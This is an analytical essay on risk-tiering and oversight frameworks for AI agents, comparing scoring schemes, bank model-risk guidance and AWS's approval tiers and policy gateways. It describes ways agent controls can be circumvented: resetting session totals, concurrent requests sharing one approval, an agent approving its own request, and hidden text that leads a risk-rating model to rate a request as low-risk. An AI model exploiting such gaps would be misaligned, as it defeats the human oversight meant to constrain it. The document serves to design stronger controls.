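Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average never changes the tier given by the highest factor, although they say it helps to separate the low and medium tiers. If every factor scores 1, the average is 1, so the requirement that it be below 1.5 adds nothing. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one factor must score 2 or 3, which already rules out the lowest tier. The autonomy level could still change the tier if an assessor rated it inconsistently with the autonomy factor.

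Designers of other scores may have the same problem without noticing. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well developers have engineered an agent, using a weighted score and minimum requirements for each level. When the method was applied to 30 public software projects, the requirements alone decided the levels. It makes sense to check whether a weight can change any agent's tier before debating whether to set it at 0.3 or 0.4.

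#### Seven illustrations, none of them low-risk

Liu and colleagues score a typical example of each of seven kinds of agent:

| Agent type | Average | Highest factor | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 3 | Top |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 | Top |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | 3 | Top |
| Decision support system | 1.42 | 3 | Top |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 | Middle |
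| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | Middle |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 1.17 | 2 | Middle |

Four types reach the top tier and none is in the lowest. The autocomplete tool only suggests code, which a developer can ignore, and Liu and colleagues expect this kind of tool to be in the lowest tier. It is in the middle tier because it remembers the current session and can see the company's own code, either of which would be enough to put it there. An agent can therefore be in the lowest tier only if it has no memory and uses no internal information, which excludes most agents that a company would find useful.

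The transaction agent has the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues describe such agents as executing purchases, payments and claims, and the rubric gives 3 points for "full transaction execution authority". Yet the agent in the example scores 1 on action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, and 1 on reversibility, which means its actions are fully reversible. If its action authority were 3, it would be in the top tier, which would then contain five of the seven types.

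Liu and colleagues do say that the middle tier is arguably the lowest suitable for a customer-facing transaction agent, and that small additions would raise it. Their employer, the Responsible AI Institute, also warns in *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* that a "helpful assistant" that executes transactions without human review is not low-risk. Still, a company that copied the published scores for its refund agent would put that agent in the same tier as an autocomplete tool.

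#### Why the top tier fills up

The more factors can put an agent in the top tier, the more agents will be there. If each factor independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, the share of agents in the top tier would be

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$$

With four factors instead of twelve, the share of agents in the top tier would be 34%. In practice, an agent that scores 3 on one factor often scores 3 on others, so fewer agents reach the top tier than if the factors were independent. In the seven illustrations, 11 of the 84 scores (13%) are 3s. If these were spread at random, about 81% of agents would be in the top tier, but the actual share is 57%.

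Liu and colleagues expect the objection that they are too strict. They mention that Britain's National Health Service adopted software that listens to consultations, despite its high-risk features, and that the software now saves clinicians time. They reply that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". They also argue that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products built without governance in mind won't survive once the rules become binding.

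The principle is right for properties that are dangerous by themselves. The maintenance agent can destroy the company's records, and having only session memory should not offset that risk. The principle is much less convincing for long-term memory or outside connections, which may make an error more likely or more serious but do little harm if the agent has no sensitive data and no power to act. The argument for strictness therefore supports a short list of critical factors better than a list of twelve.

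A crowded top tier also makes reclassification less useful. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its tools or abilities change. But if the company gives the literature agent the power to send payments, the agent stays in the top tier, and a manager who looks only at the tier would not see that it has become far more dangerous. The top tier may also require outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and even board approval, and reviewers who do all this for memo-writing agents have less time for the other agents.

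### Averaging, multiplying or taking the worst factor

The three formulas combine their inputs differently. MI9 averages them. Narayanan and Nagaraj multiply impact by autonomy, then take a weighted sum of that product and tool risk. TrustX, in effect, uses the worst factor. How a formula combines its factors can matter more than which factors it includes.

#### Averaging lets safe features hide dangerous ones

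The danger of averaging is clearest when the score includes reversibility. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) rates agents from 1 to 3 on four factors: autonomy, reversibility, blast radius, and how quickly the agent's policy changes. A weighted average of at least 2.5 triggers mandatory controls. With equal weights, the maintenance agent might score 2 for autonomy, 3 for reversibility, 3 for blast radius, and 1 for policy change. Its average would be 2.25, too low to trigger the controls, even though it has the worst rating for both severity factors.

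Each institution chooses its own weights, so it could fix this case by giving reversibility and blast radius 40% each and the other two factors 10% each, which raises the average to 2.7. But adding more factors would then reduce the weight of the two that matter most, unless the institution kept those weights fixed.

Averaging makes sense for several rough measurements of the same thing, such as three reviewers' estimates of how much a deletion would cost. Autonomy and reversibility are different things, so a low value for one is not evidence that the other is wrong.

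#### Multiplying works if small numbers are believable

Multiplication is better justified because expected loss is a product. But a factor that is small because of a hopeful assumption can make the score too low, as when Narayanan and Nagaraj's score relies on approvers.

A factor of zero is riskier still because it cancels all the others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which aims to make agents insurable, multiplies the other features of each action by its irreversibility. A read-only action has zero irreversibility, so under this formula it creates no loss that a customer could claim for. This is sensible for an agent that reads public papers but not for one that could leak medical records, so anyone who uses irreversibility as a multiplier should count disclosure as irreversible.

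*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. Its framework for drug development starts with a score from 1 to 10 for what the agent does, from retrieving information to changing its own behaviour over time. The assessor then multiplies that score by up to 1.5 if the effects are hard to reverse, up to 1.5 if people can't easily see how the agent reached its result, and up to 3 for the effect on patients. None of the multipliers is below 1, so a favourable answer can't cancel an unfavourable one.

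They also treat human review as a control, which the assessor considers after the initial rating. That rating should cover whatever the agent could plausibly reach if a control failed, including through its credentials. An assessor would therefore have to count the stray token at PocketOS.

Burugupalli and colleagues suggest that companies could replace the effect on patients with another kind of consequence. Suppose all three example agents have clear logs, and the consequence multiplier is 1 for the literature agent, 1.5 for the refund agent and 3 for the maintenance agent.

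| | Starting score | Reversibility | Consequence | Result | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature agent | 8: plans and carries out steps towards a goal | 1 | 1 | 8 | Moderate |
| Refund agent | 7: carries out approved kinds of action | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15.75 | High |
| Maintenance agent | 8: plans and carries out steps towards a goal | 1.5 | 3 | 36 | Critical |

This matches the order by cost of error. The starting score still has a lot of influence because it can vary tenfold, while reversibility can vary only by half. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that reads health data and writes a report scores 10, just enough for the high category, although people must approve its work at four points and can easily reject its output.

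Burugupalli and colleagues set minimum categories as a safeguard. An agent that affects direct patient care goes in at least the second-highest category, whatever its total score, and in the highest if it can also act by itself. This minimum has the same effect as the worst-factor rule in TrustX, but only for the factor that measures the most serious harm.

#### Taking the worst factor needs a short list

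The worst-factor rule works well for severity but badly for likelihood. An agent needs only one way to destroy a company to be a severe risk. But several features that each make an error slightly more likely don't add up to a catastrophe, and an agent that is certain to make small mistakes doesn't need the board's attention.

As a practical compromise, the company could apply the rule to only four of the TrustX factors: action authority, blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. The literature agent scores no higher than 2 on these, so it would drop to the middle tier, while the other two agents would stay at the top. The company could still use the remaining eight factors to decide which agents within a tier to review first. An agent that sends thank-you emails would still reach the top tier because it would score 3 for reversibility, so the company might reserve that tier for agents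 whose irreversible errors could also be costly.

### Do the scores predict losses?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these scores predicts how much money an agent will lose or how much harm it will do. The published tests concern other things:

| | What the test covered | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 1,033 scenarios written by an AI model | Whether monitoring detects violations; it detected 99.81% |
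| *Recursive Governance* | 17 invented agents in a simulation | Whether one agent's failure blocks the agents that depend on it, and whether monitoring notices changed reasoning |
| TrustX | Seven typical agents, scored by the framework's designers | How the rules assign tiers |

Even a perfect result in these tests would be weak evidence that the tiers are right. MI9 could detect every violation by the agents it monitors closely while the refund agent, in the lowest tier, pays 2,000 bad claims.

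Xu and colleagues come closest to estimating losses in dollars, but they had no insurance records to use because "closed AI-agent claim histories do not yet exist". They based the size of losses on public incidents. Experts checked 300 of their labels and accepted 295, which suggests that the labelling rules are sensible, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the amounts. In a separate test on 5,000 runs by coding agents, their risk score ranked dangerous runs above safe ones only somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.637 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A more complicated method, a neural network trained on the same runs, did only slightly better, at 0.676.

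A score also can't predict much if assessors disagree about the inputs. Liu and colleagues list subjectivity among the main limitations of TrustX. Naik and colleagues used AI models as judges to measure how much their own ratings varied. 27 of 30 projects got the same level when the judges saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw different evidence about the same projects. Risk ratings may vary in the same way, because an assessor who has seen a list of an agent's credentials could reach a very different result from one who has read only a description of its purpose.

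Banks may eventually supply better data. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* (2026), U.S. Bank and NatWest are contributing real use cases for agents to a working group that builds on the twelve-factor model. The group plans to test agents in a controlled environment before release, and the institute is publishing its scoring rules in an open registry. If the banks also publish what goes wrong after release, others could compare each agent's tier with the losses it caused.

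That comparison would need some care, because an agent's tier determines its controls, which affect its losses. If strict controls work, top-tier agents may lose less money than lightly supervised agents in the lowest tier, making a good formula look useless. It would help to count the dangerous actions that controls blocked and estimate how much each would have cost. A bank could also score its agents under several formulas but use only one to assign controls. If a few agents in the lowest tier then caused most of the losses, the bank could check which of the other formulas would have put them in a higher tier.

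## Bank risk tiers and the argument for forbidding some actions

Banks were sorting software by the consequences of error long before they had AI agents. They use statistical models to approve loans, value portfolios and detect possible fraud, and they have too many models to check them all equally closely. So they match the amount of checking to each model's materiality, or how much depends on the model being right. A model that prices every mortgage gets a thorough independent test, while one that predicts how busy a branch will be might get a brief one.

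### Materiality in American guidance

From 2011 to 2026, the main American statement of this practice was SR 11-7, a guidance letter from the Federal Reserve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) summarises it before adapting it to agents. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own and they call the work preliminary. Under SR 11-7, a bank could manage the risk of wrong or misused models but never eliminate it. The people who checked a model needed the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. They were supposed to examine more material models more closely and to keep monitoring models after launch.

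On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides materiality into exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions. A bank might measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help it meet regulations or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. If a model is immaterial on both counts, the bank may just keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material.

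SR 26-2 treats complexity as part of a model's "inherent risk", along with the model's assumptions and the quality of its data, rather than as part of its materiality. The bank then considers inherent risk in light of materiality. A very complex model of a tiny portfolio can therefore get little attention, although complexity does affect how rigorously the bank tests material models.

The definition of materiality omits reversibility. Two models could have the same exposure and purpose even if the bank can correct one model's errors next month and can never correct the other's. This omission was tolerable for models that produce estimates, because someone usually has to act on an estimate before it does any harm. As Nagaraj and Lee point out, an agent's output is the action itself, so it may do harm before anyone has a chance to step in.

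A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI model remain in scope. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, so the exclusion doesn't permit banks to run agents without controls.

The guidance, meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, is also fairly weak where it does apply. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. An article in American Banker complains that bankers must sort out many questions about agents for themselves. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask the public for information on AI models, including agentic ones.

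SR 26-2 excludes the refund agent because it is agentic. If the bank replaced the agent with a program of fixed rules, SR 26-2 would exclude that too, because the program would not count as a model. Canada's directive would cover the program if it made decisions about clients. Canada's approach is better for tiers based on the cost of error, since a bad rule can pay out just as much money without AI.

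### Why Singapore counts complexity

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), took the opposite approach to scope in guidelines issued on October 7, 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, confirms that this includes AI agents. Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on controls throughout each AI system's life. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

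The November 2025 draft's materiality test had at least three parts: impact, complexity and reliance (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the draft). The adopted wording may differ. In the draft, complexity counted towards materiality itself, unlike in SR 26-2. ASIFMA, a trade association for financial firms in Asia, preferred a different emphasis, writing in its response that oversight should be "anchored in context, use, and impact" (ASIFMA, 2026).

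Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's summary, explains complexity as "model opacity, data issues", which makes the reason for counting it clearer. If staff can't see how a model reached its answer, they will find it harder to tell when the answer is wrong. Errors may then be more frequent, and people may discover them too late to repair. That delay is a good reason to include opacity even in a test that is mostly about harm.

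But opacity is different from having many steps and tools. The refund agent, with three steps, and the literature agent, with forty, could run on the same language model, which would be equally hard to explain in both. Opacity would then give a bank no reason to rank the literature agent higher. Reliance, which Waystone links to critical decisions and customer outcomes, would rank the refund agent higher, because its decision alone releases money, while a colleague reads the literature agent's memo before acting on it.

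Under the draft, institutions would also assess materiality twice, before and after applying controls. If the first rating sets the minimum controls, safeguards can't lower those requirements, though they can in Canada. The bank can then use the second rating to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### An expected-loss formula for agents

Nagaraj and Lee propose tiering agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. They measure autonomy by the number of steps between human checkpoints. In one of their examples, an agent that makes irreversible payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model. They explain how each factor affects the harm but give no scale or cut-offs, so two banks could still disagree about where an agent belongs.

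Their starting point is the formula banks use for bad loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan that the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. For agents, this becomes

$$\text{EH} \approx \text{PHA} \times \text{SGH} \times \text{BR}$$

where EH is expected harm. Their equations 1.6 and 1.7 define the first two factors:

$$\text{PHA} = 1 - (1 - h)^T$$

$$\text{SGH} = \text{magnitude} \times (1 - \psi), \qquad \psi = P(\text{detect in time}) \times P(\text{remediate} \mid \text{detected})$$

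| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $h$ | Chance that a single consequential step is harmful |
| $T$ | Number of consequential steps before a person checks |
| PHA | Probability of at least one harmful action in those steps |
| Magnitude | Size of the harm before any repair |
| $\psi$ (psi) | Recoverability: the chance that someone notices in time, times the chance that they can then repair the harm |
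| SGH | Severity given harm, after allowing for repair |
| BR | Blast radius: how many records, accounts or dollars the action can reach |

The first equation matches the earlier one for errors in a chain of $n$ steps, except that $T$ counts only the steps where a harmful action is possible. Most of the literature agent's forty steps only read public pages, so they add little to $T$. When $h$ is small, doubling $T$ slightly less than doubles the risk under this formula, though Nagaraj and Lee write that it more than doubles it. With $h$ at 1%, the chance of harm is 9.6% over ten steps and 18.2% over twenty.

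Suppose again that, for the maintenance agent, a 48-hour delay gives people a 95% chance of noticing a deletion in time, and that a restoration removes 98% of the $5 million in damage. If that 98% is treated as the chance of repair, $\psi$ is 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.931, and the second equation gives a severity of $345,000. This is lower than the earlier estimate of $392,500 because the equation leaves out the cost of the restoration itself.

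If a bank estimates the three factors separately and then multiplies them, it can badly understate the risk, because an attack can worsen all three at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions with a customer service agent and assumed that an attacker interferes with 3% of them. In the simulation, an attack raises $h$ for financial harm from 0.4% to 18%, cuts $\psi$ from 0.85 to 0.25 and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. By their first equation, the chance of at least one harmful action in twelve steps rises from about 5% to 91%. The average loss per session was $1,775, but multiplying the separate averages gave $838. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% involved an attack. All the inputs are invented, so the figures only illustrate how the error arises.

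### Why detection and repair may not be enough

Banks cover unexpected losses with capital, money they hold in reserve. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing similar exists for much of the harm agents do, since no reserve can make leaked data secret again. Their Theorem 1.6 gives a condition under which checking and repair also fail, so the bank has to forbid some actions.

The theorem uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. At a level $\tau$ (tau) of 0.99, it is the average over the worst 1% of episodes, where an episode is one bounded job, such as a customer session. The bank's appetite, $B$, is the highest expected shortfall it will accept. The smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe is $\theta$ (theta), and $p^*$ is the highest chance of a catastrophe per episode under any of the attack scenarios the bank considers. The argument then goes as follows:

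1. Divide the possible loss into a part that people can repair and a catastrophic part that they can't.
2. Assume that enough review and repair can shrink the repairable part almost to nothing, but that neither has any effect on the catastrophic part.
3. Give the bank unlimited review and repair, but no prevention. The catastrophic part is still there in full.
4. Take the worst 1% of episodes. If catastrophes happen in fewer than 1% of all episodes, they make up a share $p^*/(1-\tau)$ of this group, so the average loss in it is at least $\theta$ times that share. If they happen in 1% or more, the whole group consists of catastrophes and the average is at least $\theta$.
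5. If this average is above $B$, the agent is unacceptable however much the bank spends on review and repair.

In symbols, the bank needs prevention whenever

$$\theta \times \min\left\{1, \frac{p^*}{1 - \tau}\right\} > B$$

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions. The expected shortfall is therefore at least about $30,000, twelve times the bank's risk appetite of $2,500. In their simulation it is $148,000, because most of the catastrophes cost more than the minimum.

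The theorem shows that some prevention is necessary, but not that a complete ban is. How much prevention the bank needs depends on the numbers. In the paper's example, the cheapest acceptable set of controls makes about 99% of the catastrophic class of actions impossible, even though prevention is the most expensive control per unit.

### The refund agent

The result for the refund agent depends on what counts as an episode. Suppose 3% of refunds are wrong, as before, and that on one night in 1,000 a wrong rule makes the agent pay 2,000 bad claims of $500 each.

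| Episode | Catastrophe | $\theta$ | $p^*$ | Expected shortfall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refund | A wrong refund | $500 | 3% | $500 |
| One night | A wrong rule | $1 million | 0.1% | $100,000 |
| One year | At least one such night | $1 million | 31% | $1 million |

A company that assesses refunds one at a time would need prevention only if its appetite were below $500, but one that assesses a whole night's refunds against an appetite of $50,000 would need it. Asking overpaid customers for the money back wouldn't help if few of them return it. The company could still allow refunds if its payment system refused to send more than $400,000 a night, whatever the agent requests. The worst night would then cost $400,000, and the expected shortfall from wrong rules would fall to $40,000, which is within the company's appetite. If the company normally pays 1,000 refunds a night averaging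 $200, the cap is twice its normal nightly total.

The company could also have missed the problem by choosing a less suitable measure. Many risk limits use a percentile, such as the loss that a firm exceeds on only 1% of nights. A disaster that happens on 0.1% of nights doesn't affect that figure, whether it costs $1 million or $100 million. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation without controls, the 99th percentile loss was about $17,000, while the average of the worst 1% was about $166,000.

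Nagaraj and Lee also want banks to set limits for whole fleets of agents, since agents built on the same model can fail together. In their simulation, a bank would need to hold $153 per agent against bad outcomes if it ran 256 independent agents, but $782 per agent if all 256 shared a model. A bank with a separate refund agent for each brand could therefore put every agent in a low tier and still face a large loss if they all misread the same kind of claim at once. SR 26-2 likewise tells banks to assess models both individually and in aggregate.

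### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that review can't stop a catastrophic action, and its conclusion follows from that assumption with little more than arithmetic. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the assumption is "to be defended per system, not a universal law". If review blocks the action with probability $q$, the minimum expected shortfall is multiplied by $1 - q$. For the refund agent's nightly loss of $100,000, a check that stops half of the bad batches is enough to meet the risk appetite of $50,000. In Nagaraj and Lee's own example, review would have to stop about 98% of catastrophes.

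The assumption is right when people see the action only afterwards, as at PocketOS, but often wrong when the action is held for review. If the company holds refunds until morning, an employee who checks twenty of them against the refund policy will almost certainly catch a batch in which every claim is bad. But if the employee checks them against the faulty rule someone entered in the system, all twenty will look correct and $q$ will be close to zero.

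A second argument for prevention works even if review is quite good. In an earlier simulation in the same chapter, Nagaraj and Lee let review block irreversible transfers. A catastrophe still got through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or roughly 660 times a year at a million sessions a year. This argument seems more persuasive than the theorem because it doesn't depend on review being useless. It does depend on volume, so it matters much more for an agent that serves a million customers than for one that runs a single batch each night.

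The theorem also needs an estimate of $p^*$, and Nagaraj and Lee regard estimating such quantities as the main unsolved problem. A company can partly get around this by calculating how rare a catastrophe would have to be. Suppose it accepts an expected shortfall of $10,000 per task from the maintenance agent. Losing the database and its backups would cost $5 million, so the chance of that must be at most 1 in 50,000 per task. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 trials without a failure, so most companies would have to remove the permission or accept a risk they can't measure.

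It is less clear that the refund agent's losses belong in the irreversible class. Nagaraj and Lee list irrevocable payments among the harms that no reserve can undo, but a company that loses $1 million can replace it from its reserves. Although the payment can't be reversed, the company's loss isn't permanent in the way that a leak of medical records is. If the company has plenty of money, it could reasonably raise its risk appetite instead of capping the refunds. It can't do this when customers bear the harm, because it can't work out from its own reserves how much harm customers would accept.

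### Prohibition and the agent's usefulness

Prevention can make an agent much less useful, as when a refund agent can't pay refunds. Nagaraj and Lee's calculation finds the cheapest acceptable combination of review, repair and prevention, but it doesn't separately count the value of the work the agent would no longer do. When the dangerous action is the agent's main purpose, that lost value could easily be the largest cost.

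Their practical solution is to send the irreversible action through "a separate non-agentic path with its own authorisation". The refund agent would read the claim, judge it and write a payment request, but would have no access to the payment system. An ordinary program would check that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the night's total is under the cap. It would then send the money, perhaps after a person had approved any unusual requests. Replit's approval step for changes to live databases works similarly.

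This keeps most of the agent's value, because reading and judging claims is what takes people so long. But someone has to build and maintain the program, and on the day of a product recall, honest customers may have to wait until a manager raises the cap.

The separate route protects the company only as far as its checks are independent of the agent. If the program pays whatever the agent marks as valid, the agent still controls the money in practice. Even the checks above wouldn't catch the wrong rule. The 2,000 bad claims could all come from real orders that nobody had refunded before, so the program would pay them until it reached the cap, and the company would lose $400,000 instead of $1 million. To lose less, the company would need the program to check each claim against a copy of the refund policy entered by someone other than the agent.

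Financial firms in Singapore have already tested a version of this in payments, wealth management and other areas. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the design, which MAS published in a July white paper with financial institutions and technology firms. Checkpoints verify and record each action an agent proposes before it takes effect, and test it against set mandates and risk limits. A checkpoint that enforces a fixed limit is a form of prevention, because the agent cannot exceed the limit. One that judges whether an action looks sensible is a form of review, and the bank would need to know how often it is wrong.

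The objection is much weaker for the maintenance agent, which can do its normal work without permission to delete backups. On the rare occasions when an old backup needs to be removed, an engineer can do it with separate credentials.

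## Amazon Web Services' tiers for single actions

When a bank sends irreversible payments through a separate program, as Nagaraj and Lee propose, it restricts one action and leaves the rest of the agent's work alone. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends sorting everything an agent does in a similar way. The recommendation is in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of its 2026 guidance for companies that build agents. It has three tiers:

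- Autonomous: the action is low-risk and reversible, so the agent goes ahead.
- Notify: the action is medium-risk. The agent goes ahead, and an operator knows about it.
- Approve: the action is high-risk or irreversible, so it waits for a person's explicit approval.

Canada's levels have no obvious place for harm that is permanent but small, or severe but easy to repair. AWS puts both in the approve tier, so a reviewer would have to approve every thank-you email, since a sent email can't be undone.

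A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. Agents can read without approval, but even a low-risk change needs one reviewer's approval. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, perhaps from several people. If saving a draft counts as a low-risk change, the literature agent couldn't save a memo without approval. The first page's rule seems more practical for changes that anyone can easily undo.

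AWS is recommending its own products here. Both pages explain how to set up the tiers with AWS services, and neither gives figures on how many errors the tiers prevent. AWS also keeps adding such products. On December 1, 2026, it announced a preview of Greenlight, which keeps agents within limits that a company defines (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). But a company could enforce the three tiers with another firm's software or its own.

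### One request, step by step

Suppose the maintenance agent asks to delete an old backup to free up storage. The request first reaches a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each request against written rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules are kept outside the agent's code, so security staff can change them without changing the agent. The gateway blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it.

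AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* lists permit and forbid as the only two effects a rule can have. A rule therefore can't hold a request until a person answers, and the company has to build the approve tier by combining rules with other software. AWS's *Temporal policies* shows one way to do this, with a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if an approval tool has approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour. A similar rule would stop the maintenance agent from deleting a backup until the gateway had a record of approval for that backup. Only a person should be able to give that approval, or the agent could approve its own request.

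The company also needs a way to decide which requests require approval. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could hide text there that causes the model to rate the request as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final decision, which can depend on the type of action, what it affects, and warning signs such as an unusual time of day.

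AWS recommends using a product called Bedrock Guardrails to screen the request automatically before a person sees it. This filters out content that breaks set policies, so that reviewers can focus on ambiguous cases. In one example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a guardrail check stops transfer requests that contain account numbers. Such a filter would probably do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong backup, because the request might contain nothing the filter is set to detect.

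The reviewer then gets a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. For this request, the assessment should include whether a newer backup exists and whether anyone has restored data from it. If nobody answers in time, the system sends the request to a second reviewer or falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

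If the reviewer agrees, the agent can repeat its request, and the gateway finds the approval and allows the deletion. The log records who decided, why, and when the request and the answer arrived.

For routine work, a reviewer can give standing approval to a pattern of requests, such as deleting test backups more than 90 days old. AWS says each standing approval should cover only a specific command, type of input or resource. Companies should never approve all future actions of a given type, it says, because nobody would then oversee those actions.

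### Tiering an agent or tiering its actions

If the maintenance agent has a single tier for all its actions, either engineers will spend much of their time approving requests to read log files, or the agent will be able to delete the backups without approval. With a tier for each action, the agent can read freely and needs approval only for dangerous actions.

AWS cites its coding agent Kiro, the one in the disputed December 2025 outage, as an example of tiered oversight. In supervised mode a person reviews each action, and in autopilot mode Kiro has full autonomy. But each mode treats harmless and dangerous actions alike, so the two modes are closer to tiers for a whole agent than to tiers for single actions.

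AWS has also published a scheme that tiers whole agents, in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. Every agent starts at T1, where it can only read and list. It moves up according to a score out of 100, based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. At T2 the agent may make changes, but a person approves the high-risk ones. At T4, which requires a score above 90, it has full access and people audit its work only afterwards. An agent whose safety score falls too low moves down immediately.

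None of the five measures reflects how much harm an error would do, and 50 actions are far too few to reveal a rare catastrophe. If each of the maintenance agent's tasks counts as one action and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the database, the agent has a 99.5% chance of completing 50 tasks without destroying it. It could then reach T4 and be allowed to delete the backups without asking anyone. The scheme includes checks that can block destructive-looking requests, but AWS describes them as "not a complete defense".

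A track record is still useful for actions that are frequent and do little harm when they go wrong. A safer version of the scheme would let a good record move medium-risk actions from approve to notify but keep actions that are both irreversible and very harmful in the approve tier, regardless of score.

### A tier for forbidden actions

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes four tiers for actions, based on their stakes and reversibility. The first three have nearly the same names as AWS's, and the fourth is Forbid. Its notify tier is stronger than AWS's because the person must have enough time to revoke the action, whereas an operator who only learns that a payment has gone out can't do much about it.

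The table applies both schemes to the maintenance agent. The placements are judgments.

| Action | AWS | Bahidika |
|---|---|---|
| Read server logs | Autonomous | Auto |
| Add an empty column to a live table | Notify | Approve, because it changes a live system |
| Delete customer records that a tested backup still holds | Approve | Approve |
| Delete the backups | Approve | Forbid |

Forbidding an action protects the company from a reviewer's mistake as well as the agent's. This makes most sense for very harmful actions that the agent rarely needs, such as deleting backups. None of AWS's three tiers forbids an action, although AWS's software can. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes rules that disable one tool or block every tool call, so a company using AWS's guidance could easily add a fourth tier for forbidden actions.

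The boundaries of Bahidika's fourth tier are unclear. It covers "catastrophic or irreversible" actions, which read literally would include every email, yet the examples put a templated reply to a customer under Notify. The tier requires either a ban or approval by several people, which are very different controls for an agent whose job depends on the action. The examples also put refunds under Approve, but elsewhere Bahidika describes a small mistaken refund as reversible and its harm as modest, which would suggest a lower tier.

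Bahidika also tried the tiers on 177 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. Of these, 121 fell into Auto, 9 into Notify, 6 into Approve and 41 into Forbid. This is weak evidence for the framework because the database had no rating for reversibility, so Bahidika used the system's autonomy instead. The severity rating was also based on what had happened, whereas a company has to assign a tier beforehand. The 41 Forbid cases are those that the database records as having caused tangible harm.

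Bahidika argues that, with perfect enforcement, the framework would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in the 26 of the 41 cases where the system had medium or high autonomy. Bahidika moves the other 15 down to Notify in this part of the analysis, although the scoring table puts every severe case in Forbid.

### Small actions that add up

In one of AWS's examples, a rule lets an agent process refunds of less than $500. Four refunds of $480 would each pass, for a total of $1,920. A rule of this kind checks each request separately, so it limits neither the number of refunds nor their total.

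Limits must therefore also apply to totals over time. AWS now has a policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier actions. In AWS's example, the gateway blocks transfers once the total over five minutes reaches 3,000, so the third transfer of 1,000 fails. A similar rule with a daily limit of $1,000 per customer would stop the third $480 refund.

A badly written limit can fail when requests arrive together. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. Adding up requests instead would block the third. AWS's single-use approval may have the same weakness. It counts as used only after a transfer has completed, so two transfers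 that arrive together could probably share one approval.

The totals also apply only within a session, a group of requests with the same identifier. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends starting with one session per conversation. That would be a poor choice for the refund agent. If 2,000 customers each make one bad claim in a separate conversation, the gateway counts 2,000 sessions with one refund each, and none comes near the limit. The company would need to put all of the agent's refunds in one session. A nightly cap of $400,000 would then stop the bad batch after about 800 refunds of $500. A second rule could still limit each customer if every request included a customer number.

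Even then, the limit has several gaps:

- Whoever chooses the session identifier can reset the total by starting a new session, so the agent must not be able to choose it.
- Two agents with separate identities have separate totals, even if they use the same session identifier. A company with one refund agent per brand would get one cap per brand.
- Adding or updating one of these rules ends the open sessions, and the totals start again from zero.
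- A rule can look back at most 24 hours. An error that loses $1,000 a day costs $365,000 a year without coming near a nightly cap of $400,000.

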